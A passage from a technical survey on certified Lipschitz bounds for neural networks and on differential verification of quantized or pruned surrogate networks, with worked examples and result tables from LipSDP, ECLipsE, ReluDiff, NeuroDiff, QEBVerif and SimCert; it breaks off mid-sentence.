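LipSDP gives 3, with multipliers 1 and 3. If x changes by δ and the two neurons' outputs change by u₁ and u₂, the certificate is the identity

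9δ² − (u₁ − u₂)² = 2u₁(3δ − u₁) + 6u₂(δ − u₂) + (3δ − u₁ − u₂)² + 4u₂².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of slope restriction, and the last two are squares. The output change u₁ − u₂ is therefore at most 3|δ| in size. No choice of multipliers can improve this bound, because the inequalities allow u₁ = 3δ and u₂ = 0.

That combination would require the first neuron to be on while the second is off, which never happens in this network because both switch on at x = 0. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1) has the same weights, but its second neuron switches on at x = 1, so its slope is 3 between 0 and 1. LipSDP does not use the biases, so it has to give the same bound for both functions.

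| Method | Information used | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Norm of each matrix | 4.47 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | 4 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | Weights, and slopes between 0 and 1 | 3.24 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | Weights, and slopes between 0 and 1 | 3 |
| Exact calculation | Weights, biases and the shape of ReLU | 2 |

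Kuang and colleagues use the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), with μ > λ > 0, to explain why activation functions that never decrease allow a smaller Lipschitz bound. If the slope of σ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the two terms can reinforce each other, and the best bound is μ + λ. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the second term can't add to the first, and the bound falls to μ. If the slope is always 1, the terms partly cancel, and the constant is μ − λ. For μ = 3 and λ = 1, these values are 4, 3 and 2.

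### Many layers

For a deeper network, LipSDP applies the same inequality in every hidden layer. Let u₀ = δ be the change in the input and uₖ the change in the output of layer k. Each hidden layer has its own diagonal matrix of multipliers Tₖ and satisfies

2uₖᵀTₖ(Wₖuₖ₋₁ − uₖ) ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities gives one large matrix condition. With two hidden layers and an output layer W₃, the matrix is:

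| | u₀ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | ρI | −W₁ᵀT₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | −T₁W₁ | 2T₁ | −W₂ᵀT₂ |
| u₂ | 0 | −T₂W₂ | 2T₂ − W₃ᵀW₃ |

Each further layer adds a row and a column of blocks to the matrix. Only blocks on the diagonal or next to it are nonzero, because each layer's inequality involves only the changes in that layer and the one before it. The faster methods exploit this structure.

This condition can always certify the product bound. If all neurons in layer k have the same multiplier, equal to the product of the squared norms of the later weight matrices, the terms cancel from layer to layer and the condition holds with ρ equal to the squared product bound. LipSDP, solved to optimality, therefore never gives a larger bound than the product bound. Its bound can be much smaller because it optimizes over the multipliers and keeps the terms (v − u)² that the product bound drops.

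### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier for each hidden neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one for each hidden layer. For a network with 12 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, LipSDP-Neuron has 1,200 multipliers and LipSDP-Layer has 12.

The difference between LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer matters most when neurons have very different scales. For the earlier pair of layers A = diag(10, 0.1) and B = diag(0.1, 10), with ReLU between them, the product bound is 100 and the true constant is 1. LipSDP-Neuron gives 1 because it can weight the two neurons differently, while LipSDP-Layer gives about 50. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network doesn't change the LipSDP-Neuron bound, since the multipliers adjust to compensate, but can make the LipSDP-Layer bound much looser.

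Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a network-wide version with an additional multiplier for every pair of hidden neurons, about 720,000 multipliers in all for the same network. It rests on a lemma that is false. The lemma treats the difference between two neurons' changes as if it obeyed slope restriction too:

(u₁ − u₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (u₁ − u₂)) ≥ 0.

For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), v₁ − v₂ = 2δ, and this inequality yields a bound of 2, which happens to be the true constant. But the calculation ignores biases, so it also yields 2 for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose constant is 3. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the first neuron's output rises by 3 and the second's stays at 0, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 3 × (2 − 3) = −3.

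Patricia Pauli and colleagues reported counterexamples to the network-wide version in 2021. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that keeping T diagonal avoids them, so the neuron and layer versions remain sound. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that bounds using all the pairwise multipliers almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the true constant. That result is no longer evidence that a valid semidefinite bound is so tight, because an invalid method can give a value slightly above or slightly below the true constant.

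### What the calculation costs

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. For their own training method, which uses a closely related condition, ul Abdeen and colleagues estimate that the computation in the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. At that rate, doubling either the width or the depth of a network requires eight times as much computation. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe LipSDP's computation as exponential in depth. Standard solvers need only polynomial time for such problems, so "exponential" is better read as describing how steeply the running times rose in practice.

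A simple remedy is to cut the network into groups of layers, apply LipSDP to each group and multiply the resulting bounds, but this brings back the product bound's weakness at every cut.

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids that loss by using the many zero blocks to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The advantage over LipSDP grows with depth. EP-LipSDP instead rewrites the problem as optimising an eigenvalue. This keeps the optimal bound the same and allows solvers that use only gradients, which need much less memory.

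ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, works through the network one layer at a time. After layer k, it stores a matrix Mₖ with the following property: if the input changes by at most 1 in length, then the change uₖ in that layer satisfies

uₖᵀMₖuₖ ≤ 1.

The possible changes therefore lie in an ellipsoid, which serves the same purpose as the box in interval propagation. To choose the multipliers for layer k, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that involves Mₖ₋₁ and the weight matrices Wₖ and Wₖ₊₁. It then computes Mₖ and moves to the next layer. Splitting the large condition this way does not itself loosen the bound. The bound can be looser than LipSDP's only because ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers without using any weights beyond the next layer's.

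The time needed grows in proportion to depth, and the memory needed for the calculation doesn't grow with depth. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small semidefinite programs with a formula that gives one multiplier per layer. For the two-neuron example, ECLipsE gives 3, the same as LipSDP-Neuron, because there is only one hidden layer. ECLipsE-Fast gives √12, or about 3.46.

### Comparisons on deep networks

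*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods on networks of up to 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each. The networks are controllers in a feedback loop, and the paper bounds how much the whole loop can amplify a disturbance. A smaller Lipschitz bound for the network gives a smaller bound for the loop. The table shows results for the simpler of the paper's two test systems. The first row comes from a single semidefinite program for the network and the rest of the loop together, while the other rows come from methods that reduce the network to one Lipschitz bound. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-SN are variants of ECLipsE-Fast.

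| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and loop together | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
| EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | 7.86 | 7.39 | 7.67 | over an hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 10.75 | 9.16 | 14.74 | 10.61 |

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the joint calculation and a version that exploits the zero blocks both failed at 80 layers (4,000 neurons). Only the methods based on formulas finished for 5,000 layers. These figures are bounds for the loop, so we can't tell from them how far each Lipschitz bound is from the product bound or the true constant. This way of bounding the loop also works only when the network's constant is small. The test is therefore better evidence of which methods can handle very deep networks than of how tight their bounds are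 for networks that strongly amplify errors.

Reducing the network to one number discards information that could tighten the bound. Wang and colleagues also analysed a spacecraft docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The joint calculation gave a bound of 1.15, while the best Lipschitz bound led to 1.79. Keeping some information about how the network and the spacecraft interact lowered the latter to 1.23.

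Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. For networks of 5 to 25 layers with 10 to 60 neurons each, they allowed ten minutes per calculation. LipSDP-Neuron gave some of the tightest bounds, but its running time rose quickly with depth. ECLipsE gave somewhat looser bounds, and its running time rose only linearly. For networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each, they allowed an hour. LipSDP finished in time only when they split the networks into groups of ten layers and ran three calculations in parallel.

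The two papers report conflicting results for EP-LipSDP. Wang and colleagues solved it with an algorithm called LipDiff and found that it gave the tightest bounds of the methods that scale beyond 60 layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, LipDiff gave the loosest bounds on the smaller networks and values above the product bound on the larger ones. LipSDP's optimum can't exceed the product bound, so LipDiff must have stopped far from the optimum on the larger networks. LipDiff is an eigenvalue method that approaches its answer gradually, and the result depends on its settings and on the network.

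### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

Kuang and colleagues tested how much a semidefinite bound improves on a far simpler calculation. They used a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained to recognise MNIST handwritten digits.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not given |
| Product bound after optimised rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

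They expected LipSDP to take several times as long as ECLipsE. A standard optimiser chose each hidden neuron's scale for the rescaled bound. The idea behind this bound starts from ReLU, but the bound also holds for other activation functions whose slopes stay between −1 and 1.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement. This is true if the improvement is measured by subtraction, as 4.84 out of 8.90. Ratios are more natural for quantities that multiply over layers, and by that measure rescaling accounts for slightly less than half, since it lowers the bound by a factor of 1.22 and ECLipsE lowers it by a factor of 1.50. They add that the gap nearly disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

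A factor of 1.5 is small next to the factors of thousands or millions in earlier examples, but this network has only three layers over which its product bound could grow. The result therefore doesn't show how much either method would gain on a deep network, but it supports trying rescaling first, since rescaling takes so little computation.

### Local Lipschitz constants

All the semidefinite bounds so far are global: they hold for every pair of inputs. On a small region of inputs, many neurons never switch, and a method that can identify them knows their slopes exactly. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 method, does this for inputs within a given distance r of a chosen centre. At each layer, it takes the following steps:

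1. It runs the network on the centre to get each neuron's value there.
2. It uses the stored ellipsoid to bound how fast each neuron's value can change with the input.
3. It multiplies that rate by r to get a range for the neuron's value before the activation function.
4. It narrows the slope limits to those that occur within the range, chooses the layer's multipliers and computes the next ellipsoid.

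A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 if its input range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. Knowing the input range also narrows the slope limits for smooth functions such as tanh. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never increase the optimal semidefinite bound. If every neuron in a layer has a known slope, the layer is linear on the region, and the program multiplies its matrix into the next one, so the bound fully accounts for any cancellation between the two matrices.

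Biases affect these bounds through the neurons' values at the centre of the input region. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) with x within 0.5 of 1, the first neuron's input ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 and the second's from 0.5 to 1.5, so both are always on and the bound is exactly 2. On a region around x = 0, both neurons can switch, and the bound returns to 3.

The effect can be very large in deep random networks. For one with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region, which is a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani reduced the region's radius from 5 to 1/3,125, the most accurate version's bound dropped sharply at 1/25 and came close to 0.0015 for the smallest regions. In those regions, nearly all of the factor of 2 × 10¹³ between the product bound and the slope is overestimation. For the larger regions, the true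 constant may be well above the slope at the centre, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is overestimation.

Comparisons between local and global methods need care for the same reason. The local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the bound from LipSDP cut into groups for random networks of 40 layers with 100 neurons, and more than 10⁹ times smaller for those of 60 layers with 120 neurons. These networks were almost flat on the chosen region. For most of the other large networks, the local method, the grouped LipSDP and the global ECLipsE gave similar values. The extreme factors therefore come mainly from bounding the Lipschitz constant on a smaller domain.

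Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, which they had trained to have small slopes. Its product bound was 236. They used Lipschitz bounds to compute how far an image can change with the predicted class guaranteed to stay the same, and the local bounds increased this distance by an average factor of 6.14.

### Tail constants in a surrogate's error bound

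Tail constants can replace the products of layer constants in the earlier bound on a surrogate's end-to-end error. If Lₖ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of all layers after layer k, then

eₙ ≤ d₁L₁ + d₂L₂ + ⋯ + dₙ₋₁Lₙ₋₁ + dₙ.

Xu and Sivaranjani's certificates apply to any run of consecutive layers, so they can be used to get every Lₖ. They also apply to chosen outputs, so they can be used to bound the error in a single class score. A network with 12 layers has 11 tails, and ECLipsE has to start again for each one because its stored ellipsoids describe only the layers before a given point.

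A LipSDP certificate for the whole network also provides weaker bounds for all the tails without extra computation. If an error vector e arises after hidden layer k, setting the earlier changes to zero in the large matrix condition shows that the output changes by at most √(2eᵀTₖe). Each neuron's multiplier thus limits how much an error in that neuron can change the output. In the two-neuron example, this bound is at most 2.45 times the length of e, while the true tail constant is √2, or about 1.41.

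As before, if the Lipschitz bounds are for tails of the original network, the local errors are those on the surrogate's activations. If the bounds are for tails of the surrogate, the local errors are those on the original network's activations.

Suppose a network applies ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) twelve times in a row, and each replacement for one of these two-neuron blocks adds 0.01 to its output. LipSDP's bound for a tail of m blocks is exactly 3ᵐ, because its inequalities allow every block to have a slope of 3. The end-to-end bounds are:

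| Tail bound | Factor per block | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.47 | 184,000 |
| LipSDP | 3 | 2,657 |
| True tail constant | 2 | 40.95 |

For positive inputs, the actual error is 40.95. LipSDP removes most of the overestimation, but its bound is still 65 times too large, and each additional block multiplies that factor by about 1.5. Kuang and colleagues note that the slack from ignoring biases can grow exponentially with depth in this way.

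A local tail bound would help here, because both neurons in every block are active on positive values. Like any local guarantee, it must also cover the surrogate's activations, so the calculation for tail k has to start from a region at layer k large enough to allow for the error accumulated up to that layer.

Even with exact tail constants, the sum can still overestimate the final error, because it treats all local errors as if they were as large as possible on the same input and pushed the output in the same direction. If two consecutive layers pass their input on unchanged, and one replacement adds 0.01 while the next subtracts 0.01, the final error is 0, but the bound is 0.02 because it uses only the size of each local error.

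LipSDP also requires a network that alternates linear maps with activation functions whose slopes stay within fixed bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani expect their method to extend to convolutional and residual networks. Self-attention multiplies activations by one another, so these certificates don't directly apply to transformers.

### Exact and polynomial methods

Other methods can remove slack that LipSDP leaves, but they usually need much more computation. Branch-and-bound methods divide the problem into cases, bound the constant in each and subdivide the cases with the largest bounds. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), one division at x = 0 is enough, since the bound is 2 for positive x and 0 for negative x. In a large network, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method that combines branch-and-bound with semidefinite bounds to reduce some of the slack described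 here.

Polynomial optimisation methods express the Lipschitz constant as the maximum of a polynomial under polynomial constraints, then relax this hard problem to one that solvers can handle. Kuang and colleagues note that for very small regions, the local constant can be computed to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard again as the region grows and more neurons can switch.

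## Bounding the difference between two networks directly

A surrogate usually has nearly the same weights as the original network, and both receive the same input. Differential verification therefore analyzes the two networks together and bounds the difference in value between each neuron in the original and its counterpart in the surrogate.

### What separate analysis loses

Suppose two identical ReLU neurons receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1. Interval propagation bounds each output between 0 and 1. The true difference between the outputs is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other only bounds it between −1 and 1, because the ranges don't include the information that both neurons received the same x.

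Combining the networks into one that outputs f′(x) − f(x) only partly solves this. In affine arithmetic, the linear parts of the two neurons cancel, but their error terms don't. Each error term lies between −1/4 and 1/4, so the method still allows a difference of up to 1/2.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, joined a network to a copy of itself in this way and tried to prove with existing verifiers that the two outputs were almost equal. ReluVal, which propagates intervals whose limits are linear functions of the inputs, ran for several hours without finding a proof. DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, can't find one however long it runs. Their own program, ReluDiff, finds one in less than a second. The sum of local errors from the earlier sections would also prove the outputs equal, because every local error is 0. The test therefore shows a weakness of analyzing the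 two networks separately, but not that ReluDiff improves on the product bound.

### The joint recursion

Suppose a linear layer receives h in the original network and h′ in the surrogate. The joint recursion splits the difference between the two outputs in the same way as the proof of the product bound:

W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h.

A change in the biases adds the term b′ − b. The product bound keeps only the lengths of both parts, whereas differential verification keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's difference, so it also preserves the signs.

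The two-layer example from the first section shows how much this can help. Rounding changes the first layer's rows from (2.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.1) to (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the final layer's weight on the first neuron from 4.4 to 4. Let each input coordinate lie within 0.1 of the corresponding coordinate of (1, −1).

The first neuron's value then lies between 0.9 and 1.5 in the original and between 0.7 and 1.3 in the surrogate. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −0.8 and 0.4. The recursion multiplies the weight change, (−0.1, 0.1), by the inputs and puts the difference between −0.22 and −0.18. The second neuron is off in both networks. For the output, the recursion gives

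4 × [−0.22, −0.18] − 0.4 × [0.9, 1.5] = [−1.48, −1.08].

Using separate ranges gives bounds of −3.8 to 1.24, while the true range is −1.408 to −1.152. Writing each difference as a linear function of the inputs would give the true range exactly, because no neuron switches between active and inactive within this domain.

### Passing the difference through ReLU

Let n and n′ be the values that enter a ReLU neuron in the original and the surrogate, and let δ = n′ − n. In each network, the neuron may be always on, always off or uncertain over the input region, which gives nine cases.

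| Original neuron | Surrogate neuron | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | On | δ |
| Off | On | n′ |
| On | Off | −n |
| Off | Uncertain | between 0 and the largest n′ |
| Uncertain | Off | between minus the largest n and 0 |
| On | Uncertain | the larger of −n and δ |
| Uncertain | On | the smaller of n′ and δ |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | between 0 and δ |

For example, suppose the original neuron is always on and the surrogate's is uncertain. If n + δ is positive, both neurons are on and the difference is δ. Otherwise, the surrogate's neuron outputs 0 and the difference is −n. The difference is therefore always the larger of δ and −n.

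In all nine cases, the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and δ. LipSDP relies on the same slope restriction, but applies it to one network on two inputs rather than two networks on the same input. Two identical neurons with the same input have δ = 0, so the bound on their difference after ReLU is exactly 0.

### Splitting the input region

ReluDiff represents differences as linear functions of the inputs while each neuron stays either on or off across the input range. If a neuron may switch in either network, ReluDiff usually replaces the function with constant bounds, which don't capture how the difference depends on the inputs. If the final bounds are too wide, it splits the range of one input in half and analyses each half separately, since fewer neurons can switch within each half.

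ReluDiff compares the gradients of the two networks and splits an input that can strongly affect their difference. A verifier for single networks instead splits the input that most affects the output, even if that input affects both networks equally.

Paulsen and colleagues tested the program on 49 networks and made each surrogate by truncating the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The networks were the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers, three classifiers of handwritten digits and one classifier of human activities from phone sensor data. The permitted difference was 0.05 for ACAS Xu scores, which lie between −0.5 and 0.5; 1 for digit scores, which typically lie between −10 and 10; and 0.25 for activity scores between −20 and 20. The program had 30 minutes for each case. The table shows how many cases it proved.

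| Networks and input regions | Cases | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, 3 × 100, every pixel ±3 of 255 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, 2 × 512, every pixel ±3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024, every pixel ±3 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, all three networks, 3 pixels free | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activities, 1 × 500, every input ±0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
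| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff was faster mainly because it needed fewer splits. For one ACAS Xu property, it checked about 66,000 subregions and finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal checked more than 66 million and took over six hours. On the smallest digit network with three pixels allowed to vary, ReluDiff took 24 seconds and ReluVal took 33, so joint analysis saved little time on an easy problem.

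A 16-bit floating-point number normally keeps 11 significant binary digits, so truncating a weight to 16 bits changes it by less than 0.1%. Success with such a small change is weak evidence about surrogates with only 3 or 4 bits per weight.

### Linear limits on the ReLU difference

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, reduce the loss at uncertain neurons. If δ lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the difference z after ReLU satisfies

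−l(δ − u)/(u − l) ≤ z ≤ u(δ − l)/(u − l).

Both limits are linear in δ, so they keep some of its dependence on the inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the surrogate, with inputs between −2 and 2. Then δ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the limits are δ/2 − 0.2 and δ/2 + 0.2. Affine arithmetic on the separate neurons would add error terms of half-width 1.9 and 2.0, because its slack depends on the range of each neuron. NeuroDiff's slack depends on the range of their difference, which is much smaller.

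NeuroDiff also gives some uncertain differences their own variables. The slack in such a difference can then partly cancel if the difference later reaches the same neuron by two paths with opposite signs. Each new variable adds computation, so the program introduces them mainly in early layers, where the slack has the most layers left to grow through.

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the improvements on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons and weights rounded to whole numbers.

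| Method | Limits on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Linear limits on differences | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Linear limits and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

They then tested NeuroDiff on the same 49 networks, with the same 16-bit surrogates, against a version of ReluDiff that had tighter limits on the neurons' values. When they lowered the permitted difference for ACAS Xu from 0.05 to 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 cases and the improved ReluDiff proved 91. For one property on 42 networks, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds in total, while the improved ReluDiff took about two and a half hours. On the largest digit network with 24 free pixels, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 cases and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

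### Rounded activations

Both programs assume that the surrogate computes its activations at full precision, but integer hardware also rounds every activation and clips it to a fixed range. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) accounts for the rounding by adding half a rounding step in each direction to the recursion at every hidden neuron. Clipping gives a surrogate neuron six possible states instead of three, so the paper works through 18 cases. In a small example, the maximum error was 0.044 when only the weights were rounded and 0.067 when the activations were rounded too. A certificate for rounded weights alone would therefore not cover a surrogate that also rounds its activations.

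Their program can bound the difference in two ways. The first applies the joint recursion with plain intervals. The second bounds each neuron in both networks by linear functions of the inputs and subtracts those functions. Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with subtracting ranges computed separately for each network. They used digit classifiers and 30 test images, and let each pixel vary by 3 of 255 steps. The table gives the average width of each method's range for the difference in the predicted class's score.

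| Hidden layers | Separate, 4 bits | Joint intervals, 4 bits | Linear functions, 4 bits | Separate, 8 bits | Joint intervals, 8 bits | Linear functions, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.02 | 6.65 | 3.14 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 100 | 20.27 | 20.27 | 7.11 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 |
| 3 × 100 | 47.75 | 47.75 | 14.90 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 |
| 2 × 512 | 22.69 | 22.69 | 11.11 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 |
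| 4 × 1,024 | 140.4 | 140.4 | 50.30 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 |

Going from 4 to 8 bits makes the rounding step for the weights 16 times smaller. The separate ranges don't shrink, because they reflect how much each network's output can vary rather than how similar the networks are. With one hidden layer, the joint recursion's range becomes about seven times narrower. With four wide hidden layers, the recursion doesn't help even at 8 bits, because it multiplies inherited differences by the weights at every layer and plain intervals can't cancel them. The improvement in that case comes entirely from the linear functions.

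Zhang and colleagues tried to prove five error limits, from 1 to 8, for each image and network. At 8 bits, they proved 485 of 750 cases with linear functions, 251 with joint intervals and 65 with separate ranges. At 4 bits, the numbers were 174, 65 and 63. Some of the unproved limits may be false. Without splitting, the tighter method was also slower: on the largest network at 8 bits, the linear functions took about 274 seconds per case and the separate ranges 125.

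If neither method proves that the limit holds, QEBVerif uses mixed-integer programming. It encodes both networks exactly, with integer variables for switches and rounded values, and uses a solver to search for an input on which the difference reaches the limit. The ranges from the first stage narrow the search. With enough time, the solver either finds such an input or proves that there is none. Zhang and colleagues allow an hour per case and report that this stage settles many cases that the first leaves open. The search can take exponential time, as can the exact calculation of Lipschitz constants. Li and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that divides a similar exact problem into parts and solves them in parallel on a computing cluster.

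### Guarantees for most of a region

SimCert, the 2026 method that certifies similarity on a chosen fraction of the inputs, builds on NeuroDiff's joint analysis. Li and colleagues argue that analysing f − f′ as an ordinary network ignores how closely f and f′ correspond, so worst-case deviations accumulate in each as if the two were unrelated. Joint analysis uses the small weight change directly. When a neuron is pruned, SimCert treats its entire activation as the difference, so the bound depends on how large that activation can be.

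The joint analysis yields two linear functions of the inputs that limit the output difference everywhere in the region. SimCert then treats the inputs as independent random variables and bounds the probability that the difference stays within ε. An earlier method, PROVEN, does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses their variance and is tighter when the variance is small.

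Both inequalities can be very loose. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a single input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of at least 0.139 that the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 0.236. This case is simple enough to compute the guarantee directly from the two functions. The upper one never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above about −0.556, so the probability is at least 0.778.

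A 99.99% certificate allows the difference to exceed ε on up to 0.01% of the region's volume. The linear functions still bound the difference there, but the bound may be much larger than ε. The certificate also depends on the assumed distribution. Real images don't satisfy the independence assumption because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

Li and colleagues compared this certificate with NeuroDiff's worst-case one on an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and looked for the largest radius at which each method could certify the pruned network.

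| Share pruned | Permitted difference | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 16.8% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19.3% |

Letting the guarantee fail on up to 0.01% of the region therefore increased the radius by at most a fifth, and the worst-case joint analysis alone accounted for most of the radius. On digit classifiers with 15 free pixels, SimCert's average radius at 99.99% was 0.032 for three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.017 for four, compared with 0.021 and 0.012 using PROVEN's inequality.

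### Growth with depth and region size

Analyzing the two networks jointly can remove growth that comes from a loose bound, but the bound must still grow when the error itself does. Take the previous section's chain of twelve blocks, each computing ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x). If the inputs are positive and each replacement adds exactly 0.01, every neuron is on in both networks. A difference δ becomes 3δ − δ = 2δ in the next block, so the joint recursion gives the true final error of 40.95, whereas LipSDP's tail bounds gave 2,657.

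If we know only that each replacement adds something between −0.01 and 0.01, plain intervals give a much worse bound of about 55,900, because they lose the cancellation inside each block and multiply the difference by 4 instead of 2. Giving each local error its own variable, as in affine arithmetic, brings the bound back to 40.95. No smaller bound would hold, because every replacement might add 0.01.

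The bounds also grow quickly as the input region widens. On the largest digit network, a single pass of NeuroDiff certified an average difference of 0.20 when each pixel could vary by 3 grey levels and 1.30 when it could vary by 8, so a range 2.7 times wider gave a bound 6.5 times larger. The true difference may also have grown, and only a search for inputs on which the two networks differ widely could show by how much.

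In QEBVerif's tests on one ACAS Xu network with 10-bit rounding, the linear functions gave ranges with an average width of 0.01 when each input could vary by 3 steps of its 8-bit scale, and 229 when it could vary by 26 steps. Scores in these networks normally lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a range that wide is useless. The program still proved all five error limits around one of the five test points at 26 steps, so the widths differ greatly between regions.

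Splitting can cover larger regions when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. A digit image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ subregions. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff for control systems with few inputs and leave open whether splitting works as well elsewhere. The digit certificates cover small neighbourhoods of selected test images and give no limit for images outside them.

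A bound on one class's score also doesn't ensure that both networks choose the same class, because another class's score could rise above it. ReluDiff's tests and QEBVerif's classification tests bound only one class's score. Ruling out a different choice requires bounds on the other classes' scores as well, or a direct bound on how much the winning class's lead can change.

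## Error growth measured in trained networks

Researchers measure error growth by running a network and its surrogate on the same inputs and comparing the activations after every layer. Errors usually grow far more slowly than the worst-case bounds allow, partly because an ordinary error rarely points in the direction that the layers stretch most.

### Typical and worst-case amplification

A 100-by-100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 stretches one direction tenfold and preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to it. A random vector of length 1 has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length in each of 100 perpendicular directions. Multiplying it by the matrix therefore gives an average squared length of (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99, so the typical stretch is about 1.41. For any matrix with n columns, the average squared stretch is the squared Frobenius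 norm divided by n.

Over several layers, the typical growth depends on how the layers' strong directions line up. Suppose an error passes through 11 such matrices with no activation functions between them, so that the product bound is 10¹¹. If each matrix's strong direction is unrelated to that of the matrix before it, the error typically grows by a factor of about 44. If each matrix sends its strong direction to the next one's, a random error typically grows by a factor of about 10¹⁰, a tenth of the worst case, because the small part of the error that starts in the strong direction soon dominates the rest.

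Errors from different layers also add more slowly when their directions are independent. Twelve errors of length 0.01 add up to 0.12 if they all point the same way. If their directions are random and independent, their squared lengths add on average, so the typical total is 0.01 × √12, or about 0.035.

### Noise that fades in an image classifier

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, measured how random errors travel through VGG-19, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise, scaled to 10% of the input's norm, to the input of one layer at a time and recorded the relative error in every later layer. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise moved towards the output.

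Relative error can fall even when the error itself grows. If an activation lies in the strong direction of the 100-by-100 matrix above, the matrix stretches the activation by a factor of 10 but random noise by a factor of only 1.41. Noise that was 10% of the activation's length becomes 1.4% of the stretched activation's length.

Arora and colleagues measured error growth to improve a proof about accuracy on new data. The proof compresses each layer to a lower rank and requires that no output change by more than a chosen amount. In an earlier version, following Neyshabur and colleagues, each layer's compression error could grow by the product of the layers' norms. For 12 layers of norm 2, inputs of length 1 and a permitted output change of 3, this version allows a layer to drop only singular values below 0.002% of its largest. Arora and colleagues wanted to use the much milder growth they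 had observed instead.

Their measure for a single layer is the layer cushion. It is the largest number μₖ for which

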